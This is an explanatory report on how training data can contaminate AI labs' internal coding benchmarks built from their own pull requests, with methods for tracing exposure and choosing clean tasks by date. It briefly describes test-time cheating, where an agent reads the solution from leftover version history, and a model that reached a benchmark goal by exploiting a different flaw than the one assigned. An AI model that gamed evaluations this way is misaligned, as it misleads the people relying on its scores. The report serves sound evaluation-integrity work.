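# Contamination Risk When AI Labs Train Models on Their Own Codebases

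## What counts as contamination when a lab tests models on its own past code changes

A test is contaminated when a model's training data included the answers, or material that gives them away, so the score no longer reliably measures skill. This can happen when an AI company tests a model on changes its own engineers made to its internal code. The company restores the code to its state before a change and asks the model to make that change again. If the training data included the engineer's version, the model may pass by recalling it.

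Companies run such tests to find out how close their models are to doing AI research and engineering themselves. OpenAI tracks this under its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a model must have based on its dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the framework's High level for "AI self-improvement" if it is equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, ruled out that level based on four tests, one of which used code changes made by OpenAI's own employees.

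### Repositories, pull requests and hidden tests

Software engineers keep code in a repository, a store of files and a record of every change made to them. With this record, an engineer can recover a copy of the code as it stood at any past moment, called a snapshot. To change the code, an engineer usually works on a branch, a separate line of development that doesn't affect the main code, and then opens a pull request. The pull request shows colleagues which lines would be removed and added, normally with a written explanation. They review it and ask for revisions, and then someone merges it into the main code or rejects it.

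In a hypothetical case, a company's training program saves its progress every hour so it can resume after a crash. Engineers notice that the model's error rate drops suspiciously after each restart, and one of them files a bug report. A colleague finds that the program saves the model but not its place in the training data, so after a crash it goes back to the first document and trains on the same text again. Her pull request makes the program also save a number, `data_position`, and load it on restart. If an old save file lacks the number, the program starts from zero and logs a warning. Her colleagues approve the change and she merges it.

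To turn a past code change into a test, a lab needs a snapshot of the codebase from just before the merge, a written description of the task, and automated checks that decide whether the model's change works. These checks are called hidden tests because the model can't see them. The version the engineer merged is the reference change, which benchmark builders also call the "gold patch", and it shows that the task has a solution. The model's change doesn't have to match it line by line, because any change that passes the hidden tests counts. The model's solve rate is the share of tasks it passes.

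OpenAI stopped using the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified after an audit. Its explanation describes two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they can detect when a model's change breaks something that already worked.

Hidden tests can require details that the prompt doesn't mention. In a separate review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI describes a task whose example output began with one space while the hidden test required two. A model that followed the prompt would fail, but one that remembered the reference change would get the spacing right without being any better at engineering. A test with many such requirements therefore rewards memory more than a well-made test does.

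### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing and code. The developer then trains the model on smaller, selected material, such as good code or worked demonstrations of a task. After that, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely.

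A solution can enter at any stage of training, in a different form at each. In pretraining, the restart fix would be text in a file that mentions `data_position`. In later training on selected data, it might be a demonstration, with the bug report as the question and the engineer's change as the answer. Reinforcement learning adds a case that a search for copied text would miss. If the developer turns the pull request into a practice task and grades it with the same tests, the model can find a passing change by trial and error, which training then reinforces. The model has then practised the evaluation problem, even though the engineer's own lines never appear in the data.

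All of these are exposure, which means that training included a task's solution or material that gives the solution away. Such a task is exposed, and a task without exposure is clean. Exposure becomes contamination when it changes the score enough to mislead whoever reads it. It may not change the score if the model processed the restart fix only once, among a vast amount of other text, and retained nothing it can use, or if the model could have solved the task anyway. A company can in principle establish exposure from its records, but it has to estimate the effect on the score.

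### OpenAI PRs and Monorepo-Bench

OpenAI has published results from two tests of this design. The older, OpenAI PRs, appears in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* of April 2025, where o3 solved 44% of the tasks and o4-mini 39%. The GPT-5.2-Codex report of December 2025 describes the same procedure, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored the same as its general-purpose counterpart, GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI takes the tasks directly from its internal pull requests. It gives an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files by itself) a copy of an OpenAI repository from before the pull request and a prompt describing the required changes. The agent works through command-line tools and Python, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes every hidden test specific to that task. People write the prompts, the tests and any hints.

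The human-written prompt offers a little protection, because a model that has memorised the original pull request description is not cued by its wording. But the same edit still passes the tests, so a model that has memorised the fix can still reproduce it.

The solve rate also changes for reasons unrelated to skill or memory. OpenAI suspected that an earlier model, o3-mini, had done badly because it followed instructions poorly and got the format for calling tools wrong. The company also fixed faulty grading on a minority of the tasks, and estimated that the fix might have raised older models' scores by 1 to 5 percentage points. Anyone comparing two models' scores to look for contamination has to account for effects like these first.

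Monorepo-Bench appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). A monorepo is a single repository that holds many of a company's projects, and this test draws on what OpenAI calls "a large internal repository". The procedure is otherwise the same, including the human-written prompts, tests and hints. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly higher than the models OpenAI compared it with.

OpenAI does not give the number of tasks in either test, the dates of the pull requests, or whether the repositories were in the training data. It does address such overlap for other tests in the same documents. It warns that its tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) came from the same data as the training examples, and so cannot show how the model handles new attacks. It also calls one set of biology questions "uncontaminated". The lack of similar information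 about the pull requests is not evidence that the models were trained on them, but it leaves readers unable to judge whether they were.

OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 still included Monorepo-Bench. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the benchmark as "becoming saturated", meaning that models solved so many of the tasks that the score had little room left to rise. Much of the increase surely reflects skill, given how fast coding models improved over the period. But growing exposure would also raise scores, and the published descriptions provide no way to separate the two effects.

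The newer set of tests includes 41 real bugs from OpenAI's internal research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. These bugs also have known solutions inside the company, so the same question arises of whether the model had been exposed to them.

### What a model may already know about a task

A model that is given the restart bug as a task and passes may have had any of several kinds of prior knowledge, or none.

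The model may know which folder holds the code for saving progress, which helper function the engineers use for warnings, and how they name their tests. This is repository familiarity, knowledge of a codebase's structure, names and conventions. It is not exposure, because it doesn't include the solution. An engineer who has worked at the company for six months has it too. Familiarity saves the model some searching and can raise its score above that of an equally able model new to the code. Whether it should count as skill depends on how the result will be used.

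The training data may have contained a description of the problem. If the bug report only describes the odd drop in the error rate after each restart, the model learns roughly what the prompt would tell it anyway. But bug reports usually go on to discuss the cause. Somebody comments, "I don't think we ever save our place in the data", and for this task the diagnosis is most of the work. A discussion like that counts as exposure even if it contains no code. Anyone who sorts tasks into exposed and clean has to read these threads or assume they give away the diagnosis.

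The training data may also have contained the solution. The obvious case is the pull request itself, which shows the code before and after the change. But every snapshot of the codebase taken after the merge contains the fix too, at least until someone rewrites that part of the program, and nothing marks it as the answer to a test. The fix can also appear in similar code elsewhere, for example when another team copies the idea into its own training program a month later.

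OpenAI reports a case in which a model recalled a different problem from the one it was given. ExploitBench is a public benchmark in which models must turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra the description and patch of a flaw from 2023. Astra failed to build a working attack from it, then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and broke in through that one. OpenAI believes that exposure to historical flaws may have inflated Astra's score of 100% on the benchmark. One episode is not enough to estimate by how much, but it does mean that a check limited to each task's own reference change would be too narrow.

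Finally, the model may find the solution during the test. If the people who set up the restart task restored the files to their earlier state but left the complete version history on the machine, the agent can list the later changes and read the engineer's fix. A model with internet access could also look up the solution online. OpenAI ran OpenAI PRs without browsing because it feared its internal code would leak onto the internet, and the same restriction prevents a model from looking anything up there. This kind of cheating invalidates a score as much as recall does, but because it doesn't depend on training, preventing it requires sealing the test environment rather than changing the training data.

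### Unpublished code and public benchmarks

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, works much as OpenAI's internal tests do. It pairs resolved issues (problem reports) from 12 open-source Python repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing website, with the pull requests that fixed them. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix. The iss, the fix and the repository's tests are all on the open web, so a developer that gathers its training text there will pick them up unless it takes steps to exclude them. A web crawler can reach a company's internal code only if the code leaks or the company publishes part of it, so crawling is a minor route to contamination for internal tests.

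A test built from a lab's own pull requests can be contaminated even if the lab never published them. OpenAI treats its biology questions as uncontaminated because it created them in-house with a partner, Gryphon Scientific, and never published them. That inference is fairly safe because the questions were written for the test. A pull request, by contrast, goes through the company's working systems before anyone thinks of making a test out of it, and it leaves traces in the repository, in review comments, and in the sessions of whatever coding agents the engineers use. These traces aren't public, but the people who assemble the training data work for the same company and could include them.

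OpenAI's public descriptions of its training data do not make clear whether the data includes the company's own code changes. OpenAI lists information from the public internet, information from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". An engineer's pull request might or might not belong in the last group. The Astra report mentions only "diverse datasets". It also describes a safety check that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI evidently has a lot of material from everyday agent work and finds uses for it. The report does not say whether those uses include training.

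The company therefore owns the code, the training data and the test. This helps the test's builders in one way, because they can ask colleagues what went into training and look it up, which outside users of a public benchmark cannot do with a closed model. But outside readers cannot inspect any of the three, whereas with SWE-bench they can at least read the tasks, check the dates and complain about a bad hidden test. Until 2026 OpenAI also reported results on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. OpenAI then reviewed the set and found that some of the problems could not be solved under test conditions, a flaw that nobody outside the company could have noticed.

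## Tracing how code changes reach the training data

Before the engineer in the hypothetical restart case merged her fix, several company records already contained parts of it. These included her editor's logs, the pull request with its review thread and, if she worked with a coding agent, the session transcript. Some of these records resemble the later test much more closely than others.

Google has published detailed accounts of training models on such records. *Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023) presents DIDACT, a method that trains models on the steps of software development, such as edits, failed builds and reviews, as well as on the resulting code. Google could do this because its tools had logged every operation on its code for decades. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes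 Gemini for Google, a version of the company's Gemini model for its own developers. Google made it by further training Gemini on about a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of internal engineering data, which includes most of the records through which the restart fix could reach a model.

### Code, pull requests and reviews

In a snapshot of the repository, the fix is ordinary code, and a model trained to predict the file token by token may learn that the save function writes `data_position`. Kini and colleagues also use fill-in-the-middle, which cuts a file into three parts and trains the model to produce the middle part from the text on either side. If the middle part happens to contain the lines that load `data_position`, the exercise is a small version of the later test, with the same surrounding code and the same lines missing.

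Pull requests come closer still. Google calls them changelists, and it turns them into examples in which the prompt is the original code plus the changelist's description, and the target is the patch the engineer submitted. Training on these examples raises the probability

P(patch | original code, description)

and a model with a high value for that probability on the restart fix will pass the restart test. For this kind of data, Kini and colleagues count the model's prediction errors only on the tokens that changed. In a snapshot, the restart fix is a dozen lines among thousands, but in a changelist example all of the training goes into those dozen lines. A lab that only asks whether its repository was in the training data will miss this difference, which probably matters more to the score than the number of copies.

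Code reviews contribute pieces of the solution. Suppose a reviewer asked the engineer what would happen to save files created before her change, and she then added the default of zero and the warning. Google builds training examples from such exchanges, each with the code before the comment, the comment, and the code that resolved it. Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML* describes an early tool based on this data and reports that reviewers at the company leave millions of comments per year. The example from the restart review would contain only the part of the fix that people most easily overlook, which a careful author of hidden tests would probably check.

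Editor and build logs contain unfinished versions of code. For its build-repair tool, Google collected what Google Research's *Safely repairing broken builds with ML* calls "resolution sessions", each a series of code snapshots and build logs from one engineer's workspace, from when the build first broke to when it worked again. Kini and colleagues extracted millions of training examples this way without labelling them by hand. If the engineer misspelled a variable name in her first version of the restart fix, the session starts with a broken file that already contains nearly all of the solution. That file predates the merge, so the fix could have entered a dataset before the merge date. Some sessions also come from work that nobody ever merged, so a search of accepted pull requests won't find that work.

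### Design documents, tickets and chat

Kini and colleagues also trained on written discussion. They first used design documents, technical documentation and an internal question-and-answer site, and later used question-and-answer pairs from the logs of internal chatbots. If an engineer asked one of these chatbots why the error rate falls after every restart and got a correct answer, the logs would contain a short summary of the solution.

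Some of Google's longer training examples also join tickets to code. They follow a bug over time and combine the issue text with the resulting changes, up to the model's context limit. For the restart case, a single example could contain the bug report, the comment that nobody saves the place in the data, and the patch. In Kini and colleagues' illustrative data mixture, issues and their fixes make up 22%, changelists 20%, and documentation and other knowledge only 5%. Even that small share can matter, because a design document that explains the intended behaviour may reveal more of the solution per token than the code does.

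They do not name workplace chat as a source. If a lab does use chat, exposure is harder to trace than with tickets, because a message such as "it's the data loader, we never restore it" includes no pull request number and may not include the program's name.

### Published code and its copies

If the company in the example releases its training program as open source, web crawlers can collect the fix, and other people start copying it. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) measured how widely HumanEval, a public set of short Python problems, had been copied. They searched GitHub for each problem's prompt and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were exact duplicates. A company's training program is less popular than HumanEval, so it will have fewer copies. But even if a lab leaves its own public repository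 out of the training data, it can still pick up a fork, which is a separate copy that others develop further.

Code also moves from public repositories into internal ones. Engineers often import a fix from an open-source library into the company's repository, which creates an internal pull request whose solution was already on the web. A test builder who assumes internal changes are private would count that pull request as clean.

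### Agent transcripts

An agent transcript resembles the test more than any of the records above do. It begins with a request in an engineer's words and continues with the files the agent read, its failed attempts, the final edit and the test results. A model tested on the restart bug goes through the same sequence.

Labs now produce these transcripts in very large numbers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 coding agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also keeps old sessions in a form it can restart. For its safety check of Astra on internal Codex tasks, OpenAI chose past tasks whose conversation and files it could recover, and had Astra write a new final turn for each otherwise unchanged conversation. A second model simulated the responses of Astra's tools and could run code in a reconstructed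 copy of the workspace. OpenAI reused these sessions for evaluation, which is not evidence that it trained on them, although data in this condition would need little further preparation for training.

Kini and colleagues limit their account of Google's training to work by humans. It doesn't cover agent-generated data, including full agent sessions, for either the main internal training or the later stages. It does describe training on shorter exchanges between employees and a model. In one editor feature, a developer writes an instruction for changing some code, the model proposes an edit, and the developer accepts, rejects or rewrites it. Google logs these exchanges, and after human review some of them become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. If the engineer had typed "also save our place in the data" and accepted the result, her fix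 could have entered training this way. Google anonymises the logs, which protects her identity but leaves the fix in them. Anonymising may also remove the information needed to connect the exchange to her pull request later.

Meta planned to collect more than this. The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees' computers* describes a programme that captured US employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots for AI training. Meta wanted to teach models ordinary computer use, such as choosing from a menu, and considered them good at coding already. But if an engineer typed a fix while the software was running, the data would have included that fix. Meta suspended the programme after more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it and an engineer found that the data was accessible across the company, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Meta tried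 to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

Testing a model also generates transcripts that can end up in training data. Matton and colleagues point out that when outsiders evaluate a model through a company's API, the company receives the benchmark questions. If annotators later prepare a sample of that traffic for training, the questions are included, often reworded so that a filter misses them. The researchers gave one commercial system fragments of HumanEval prompts that were deliberately too vague to have a single answer, and it returned the benchmark's reference solution exactly. This is good evidence of memorisation but weaker evidence that the solutions came from user traffic, since they are also widely available on GitHub. Still, the mechanism would work just as well inside a lab. If the evaluation team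 runs its tasks through the company's ordinary agent service, the logs will contain every prompt and every successful attempt, and could be used to train the next model.

### Reinforcement-learning tasks and synthetic data

A practice task for reinforcement learning needs the same ingredients as a test task, so the two can be very similar. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes the AI code editor of the same name, continued a model's pretraining and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used the same tools as the finished product, in environments meant to closely resemble real problems. Cursor also built its benchmark, CursorBench, from real engineering problems in large codebases, including its own. This similarity is good for training, but a lab that creates both practice and test tasks has to deliberately keep them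 separate.

Dividing pull requests at random between training and test sets won't keep test solutions out of training. Suppose a restart fix goes into the test set and a follow-up from two weeks later, which corrects the wording of a warning, goes into training. The practice environment for the follow-up is a snapshot from after the restart fix, so the agent opens the file and finds the test's solution in it. Reinforcement learning mostly trains the model on what it writes rather than what it reads, so reading the solution once may have little effect. But agents frequently copy nearby code into their edits, and a large practice set may take the agent through the same file hundreds of times. Reverts cause a more direct overlap. When a team withdraws a change because it broke something and merges it again the next day, the same solution appears in two pull requests, and a random split can put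 one in training and the other in the test set.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model writes, can contain a solution without repeating it word for word. Kini and colleagues took past changelists and generated plausible records of how a developer might have arrived at each one, including code searches, files opened and reasoning. For the restart fix, such a record might restate the diagnosis in new words by having the developer look for the save function, notice that it stores nothing about the data, and conclude that the program starts again from the first document. Including this data in pretraining made the model worse at calling tools after the later stages of training.

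Matton and colleagues tried to measure leakage through synthetic data for public benchmarks. They found that *evol-instruct*, a popular synthetic dataset, contains many problems equivalent to ones in HumanEval. When they added it to the fine-tuning data of one of their company's models, the HumanEval score rose by 9% and the score on MBPP, another old benchmark, by 2%. The score didn't change on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems they had commissioned to avoid such overlap. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would training on many easy problems like those in HumanEval, because the LBPP problems are harder. Matton and colleagues also leave open whether the dataset copied HumanEval or simply covered most short Python problems. A company's pull requests are much more varied than such problems, so synthetic data is less likely to match them by accident. If synthetic data about a lab's own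 code contains the solution to a test task, someone probably generated it from the original code change or from a model that had trained on that change.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its test score

A score can also be misleading even if the answer never enters training. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and compare them. If they keep the checkpoint that scores best on the internal test and report that score, it will tend to be too high. Matton and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, which is running many analyses and publishing the one that worked.

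The size of the effect depends on the number of checkpoints and how noisy the test is. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. Chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100. The best of the ten will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, or nearly 58%. Checkpoints from the same training run tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so the real gain is usually smaller. Running the winner again removes the boost from picking the luckiest score. But the winner may in fact be better at these 100 tasks than at the rest of the company's work, and a second run on the same tasks can't correct for that.

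During training, Google evaluates its internal model on tasks from product logs, including code changes, migrations and build repairs, and uses the results to select checkpoints. It also tries data mixtures on smaller models and chooses among them by evaluation results. This is normal development practice, and harmless as long as nobody later presents the same tasks as an independent test. One of Google's measures is how closely the model's code matches the developer's actual change. If some of those tasks have leaked into the training data, selecting on this measure will favour the checkpoints that have memorised the most.

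Matton and colleagues count checkpoint selection as a form of contamination. Because it doesn't expose the model to the test data, a lab can't detect it by searching the training data or fix it by removing anything. The lab needs a list of every test that influenced a choice between checkpoints or data mixtures, and a separate set of tasks for the final result. Outside researchers can barely detect this kind of contamination. Mistral Large ranked first among 28 models on HumanEval and fifth on LBPP, which could be due to selection, leaked answers, or LBPP's harder problems.

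### Internal models and released models

Gemini for Google, an internal model, is the clearest documented case of a company training a model on its own pull requests. Kini and colleagues write that they built a specialised model because general-purpose models have not been exposed to things like Google's internal libraries. Their September 2025 experiment is consistent with this. Over seven working days, 29,000 developers used either the specialised model or the ordinary Gemini, without knowing which. The ordinary model needed many more turns to get internal build rules and imports right, and the specialised one needed 23% fewer iterations per turn overall.

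If Google tested both models on old changelists, the ordinary Gemini might give a usable result, but the specialised model's result would be suspect for every changelist in its training data. Google ran both on an internal benchmark, Google SWE Tasks, where the specialised model scored 1.05 times as high as the ordinary one. It had the same advantage on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. This is mildly reassuring, because widespread recall of internal solutions should have produced a bigger gain on the internal tasks than on the public ones. However, Kini and colleagues do not report how they separated the benchmark tasks from the trillion training tokens, so we can't tell how many tasks were exposed in training.

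That experiment used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later versions may differ. Google Research wrote in *AI in software engineering at Google* that Google continues to explore its logs of internal engineering work with newer generations of foundation models. This work could lead to more specialised versions, or it could end up in the released models.

OpenAI publishes less about its data. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's CRFM research centre, gave the company zero points for disclosing what data from its products and what synthetic data it used to train o3 and o4-mini, and what kinds of content the training data contained. OpenAI had tested both models on its own pull requests. OpenAI's September 2026 account of its researchers' work gives many figures on how they use agents, but does not mention whether their code or transcripts become training data.

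The widely reported figures for Anthropic measure how much of its code Claude writes, but they don't show whether Claude is then trained on that code. Cursor has used its own codebase for a benchmark, which doesn't establish that it trained on the same repository. This public evidence neither shows nor rules out that a company trained a released, general-purpose model on its own pull requests. Readers of an internal test result should treat the question as open unless the lab answers it for the particular model.

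The answer for the released model may also not apply to the version a lab's engineers use, which is the one the lab should test if it wants to know how far AI can take over their work. A lab that follows Google's example will have trained that version on the most internal data.

### Reference changes that earlier models wrote

A person wrote the fix in the restart case, but AI now writes most recent code changes at the leading labs. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of Anthropic's code, according to a company spokesperson, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from low single digits when Claude Code launched in February 2025. Kini and colleagues put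 Google's figure at over 75%, citing a 2026 post by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

All of these are the companies' own figures, and they don't measure quite the same thing. Google's figure covers code "written or drafted" by AI, which may include drafts that people then reworked. An older Google measure counted characters and excluded pasted text. More importantly for building a test, a share of code is not a share of pull requests. An automated migration can add 10,000 lines in one pull request, while a subtle fix that took a person three days may change four. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that Anthropic concedes lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. A lab has to check who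 wrote the code in its own test tasks, because it can't work that out from the headline figure.

Suppose an earlier model wrote the restart fix, and the lab wants to test that model's successor on the task. Three things can go wrong, only one of which is contamination.

#### The successor may have trained on the session

If the successor was trained on the transcript of the session that produced the fix, the task is exposed. This is ordinary contamination once it noticeably affects the score, even if a model wrote the solution. Working with agents can also produce more solutions to the same task. OpenAI reports that more and more of its researchers run four or more agents at once. An engineer could assign four agents to the restart bug and merge the best result, leaving three other transcripts that may contain working fixes. Those fixes could pass the hidden tests even if they look different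 from the merged version. A lab that removes only the merged change and the transcript behind it would leave the other three in the data.

#### The successor may write similar code without having seen it

Two models from the same company usually share much of their training data and many of their training methods. Given the same bug, both might add a field called `data_position`, put it in the same function and word the warning in nearly the same way, even if neither was exposed to the other's change. A close resemblance to the reference change is therefore weaker evidence of recall when a related model wrote the reference.

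The resemblance can still raise the score. Suppose the hidden test checks for a field named `data_position`, but that name isn't in the prompt. The successor passes because it shares its predecessor's naming habits, while an equally good engineer who calls the field `resume_offset` fails. Removing data from training wouldn't help, so the lab has to fix the test, either by putting the name in the prompt or by checking only that training resumes from the right document.

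Training the successor on its predecessor's outputs strengthens these shared habits. The task is still clean if those outputs have nothing to do with the restart bug, but it is exposed if they include the predecessor's attempts to fix that bug, perhaps from an earlier round of this test.

#### The task may be one that models could already do

When an agent fails to fix a bug, an engineer usually takes over and becomes the author of the merged change. Model-authored changes are therefore largely the ones that models could manage at the time. Solving the same problems shows that a newer model has kept up with its predecessor, but it is little evidence that the model can do the work that still required an engineer.

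This can change a score substantially even when the model has had no exposure to the test tasks. Suppose a model solves 95% of the tasks with model-written references and 40% of those with human-written ones. On a test from early 2025, when models wrote perhaps 3% of the changes, it scores about 42%. On a test from mid-2026 with 80% model-written changes, it scores 84%. Apart from the rough shares, these numbers are invented, and they assume the human-written tasks are equally hard in both periods. In practice, the bugs left for people in 2026 are probably harder, which would lower the second score somewhat. Recent tasks are the least likely to be in the training data but the most likely to have model-written references. A lab that replaces old tasks with new ones to avoid contamination may therefore get an easier test and mistake the higher score for progress.

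Authorship alone is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. OpenAI found that over half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention by a researcher. If the engineer told the agent that the program was losing its place in the data, and the agent then wrote the fix, the agent is the author but the engineer did the hardest step. Such a task may still be a good test for a model that receives only the bug report.

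#### Authorship records

A line in the pull request saying that an AI helped is not enough to tell these cases apart. For each change it might use as a test task, a lab should record:

- which model, in which version, wrote each part of the change and of its tests, and which parts a person wrote or rewrote
- every agent session that worked on the problem, including the abandoned ones, with a link to the pull request
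- what the engineer contributed to those sessions, especially the diagnosis
- which training datasets each session and its products went into, and which models trained on those datasets

With these records, the lab can check whether the successor trained on any session about the restart bug. If it did, the task is exposed. If the records are complete and show no such session, and the lab has ruled out the other routes, a near-identical fix most likely comes from shared habits. The lab can then use the notes on the engineer's contribution to check whether the earlier model solved the bug alone. If so, the task belongs in a separate group, with its own solve rate reported next to the one for human-written changes.

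The lab has to keep such records as the work happens, because it can't reliably reconstruct a deleted session or an engineer's spoken hint a year later. For older changes, it can at least run the earlier model again from the original snapshot, with only the test's prompt. If that model passes most of the time, it could already do the task, regardless of who wrote the merged version. This works only if the earlier model hadn't trained on the fix, so the lab should use a version whose training ended before anyone started on the bug.

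## Choosing tasks by date

A model can't have trained on a solution that nobody had written when its training data was complete. A lab that knows when each solution first existed, and when the training data ended, can therefore pick out clean tasks without searching the data. This method is the time split, and it takes five steps:

1. List the training cutoff of every stage the model went through, from pretraining to the last round of reinforcement learning.
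2. Take the latest of these dates.
3. Date each task by the first appearance of its solution anywhere, whether in a branch, a draft, a design document or an experiment.
4. Add a safety margin to the cutoff, for example one month.
5. Keep only the tasks with later dates.

In symbols, the lab keeps a task if

t > max(c₁, …, cₖ) + m

where t is the date of the solution, c₁ to cₖ are the cutoffs of the k training stages, and m is the margin.

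The easiest dates to find are a pull request's merge date and the developer's published knowledge cutoff. Relying on either tends to let exposed tasks through, because most solutions exist before the merge and training data often includes material from after the published cutoff.

### When a solution first existed

Suppose a model's training data ends on 31 March and the engineer merges the restart fix on 12 May. The right date for this task is 18 March, when a colleague explained the cause in the bug report. The engineer also saved a working draft to her branch on 27 March. A copy of the bug tracker from the end of March contains the diagnosis, and a snapshot that includes unfinished branches contains the code. The task fails the test because its date is 13 days before the training data ends, although it would pass if dated by the merge, even with a margin of a month.

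Version-control records are only partly useful for choosing tasks by date. Git, the program most companies use to track changes, records both when someone first wrote a change and when someone last applied it. If an engineer moves her branch onto newer code, Git updates the second date and keeps the first. But many teams squash a branch when they merge it, which combines its changes into one and normally gives the result the date of the merge. The earlier dates then survive only in the code-review system or in old copies of the branch.

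Some solutions are much older than any branch. If the pull request imports a fix from an open-source library, the solution dates from the day the fix appeared in that library. If a team merged a change, withdrew it and merged it again, the solution dates from the first attempt. An engineer may also have tried the fix for one experiment, in a private copy of the training program, months before sharing it.

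Tracing thousands of pull requests by hand is impractical. A workable automatic rule is to date each task by the earliest of its linked ticket, the first change on its branch, the first agent session and any linked design document. The ticket's opening date is easy to look up and usually early enough to be safe, because people rarely start fixing a bug before someone has reported it.

The margin allows for traces that nobody linked to the pull request, such as a chat message, and for datasets whose final export ran later than their label suggests. To choose the size of the margin, a lab could trace 50 pull requests by hand and compare the earliest trace of each solution with the date the automatic rule gave. If the rule is less than three weeks late in 48 of the 50, a month is a reasonable margin. A margin of that size won't make up for a training stage missing from the list.

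### The cutoff of each training stage

A model might have the following history:

| Training stage | Material | Newest data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, public code, a repository snapshot | 31 January |
| Further training on selected data | Well-written code, technical documents | 15 April |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reviewed agent transcripts | 30 June |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice tasks made from pull requests | 10 August |

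The developer might well publish January as this model's knowledge cutoff, since most of its information about the world comes from pretraining. But the time split has to start from 10 August, because a lab that started from January would count more than six months of pull requests as clean, including the ones the model was trained on.

The late stages of training matter most for a test on internal code. They contain the newest data, and that data is the most similar to the test because developers choose it to teach the model to carry out tasks. A pull request used as a practice task, with a grader and many attempts, will probably leave a usable trace in the model, while the same pull request among trillions of pretraining tokens may not.

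Developers also tend to leave these stages out of the date they publish. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), which covers tests in which models predict events, warns that a knowledge cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model lacks later information. The date may cover only pretraining, and the user preference data that developers collect afterwards can leak a little about later events.

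Two dates are easy to leave off the list. For reinforcement learning, the relevant date is that of the newest file in the practice environments, which may be newer than the practice tasks themselves. If another model wrote some of the training data, that model's cutoff also belongs on the list, because its output may include solutions from its own training data. Where the records are incomplete, the lab can use the date training finished, because the model could not have processed anything created later.

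The date rule doesn't protect against checkpoint selection, which can inflate a score even on tasks newer than all of the training data.

### What published cutoffs mean

Anthropic's developer documentation gives two dates for each model. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and the "training data cutoff" is the broader range of the data used. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reliable knowledge cutoff is August 2025 and the training data cutoff is January 2026. But Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same page gives July 2025, which is the training data cutoff. A tester who relied on the help page would use the right date for Haiku, but for Sonnet would accept tasks from five months that the training data may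 cover.

Even the broader date may not apply to internal code. Anthropic illustrates that date with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on "publicly available information through July 2025". A company's own repository isn't publicly available, so any snapshot of it in the training data could have a different date.

GPT-6 Astra's published knowledge cutoff is 30 April 2026, but in its summary of Astra's training content under the EU AI Act, OpenAI states that it collected some of the data as late as 6 August. The summary doesn't link the August date to a particular training stage or kind of data. An outside tester would therefore have to choose tasks dated from 6 August onward, while OpenAI's own staff could check whether the later data included any code.

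#### Measuring a cutoff from the model's behaviour

Researchers have tried to determine models' cutoffs without relying on their developers. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They tested models with public or at least documented training data, so they could often check the result.

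The effective cutoff was March 2020, as expected, for three models trained on the Pile, an open dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020. But it was around mid-2019 for RedPajama, whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Recent web crawls contain many old copies of pages, and deduplication software misses copies with small differences, even when only the spacing differs.

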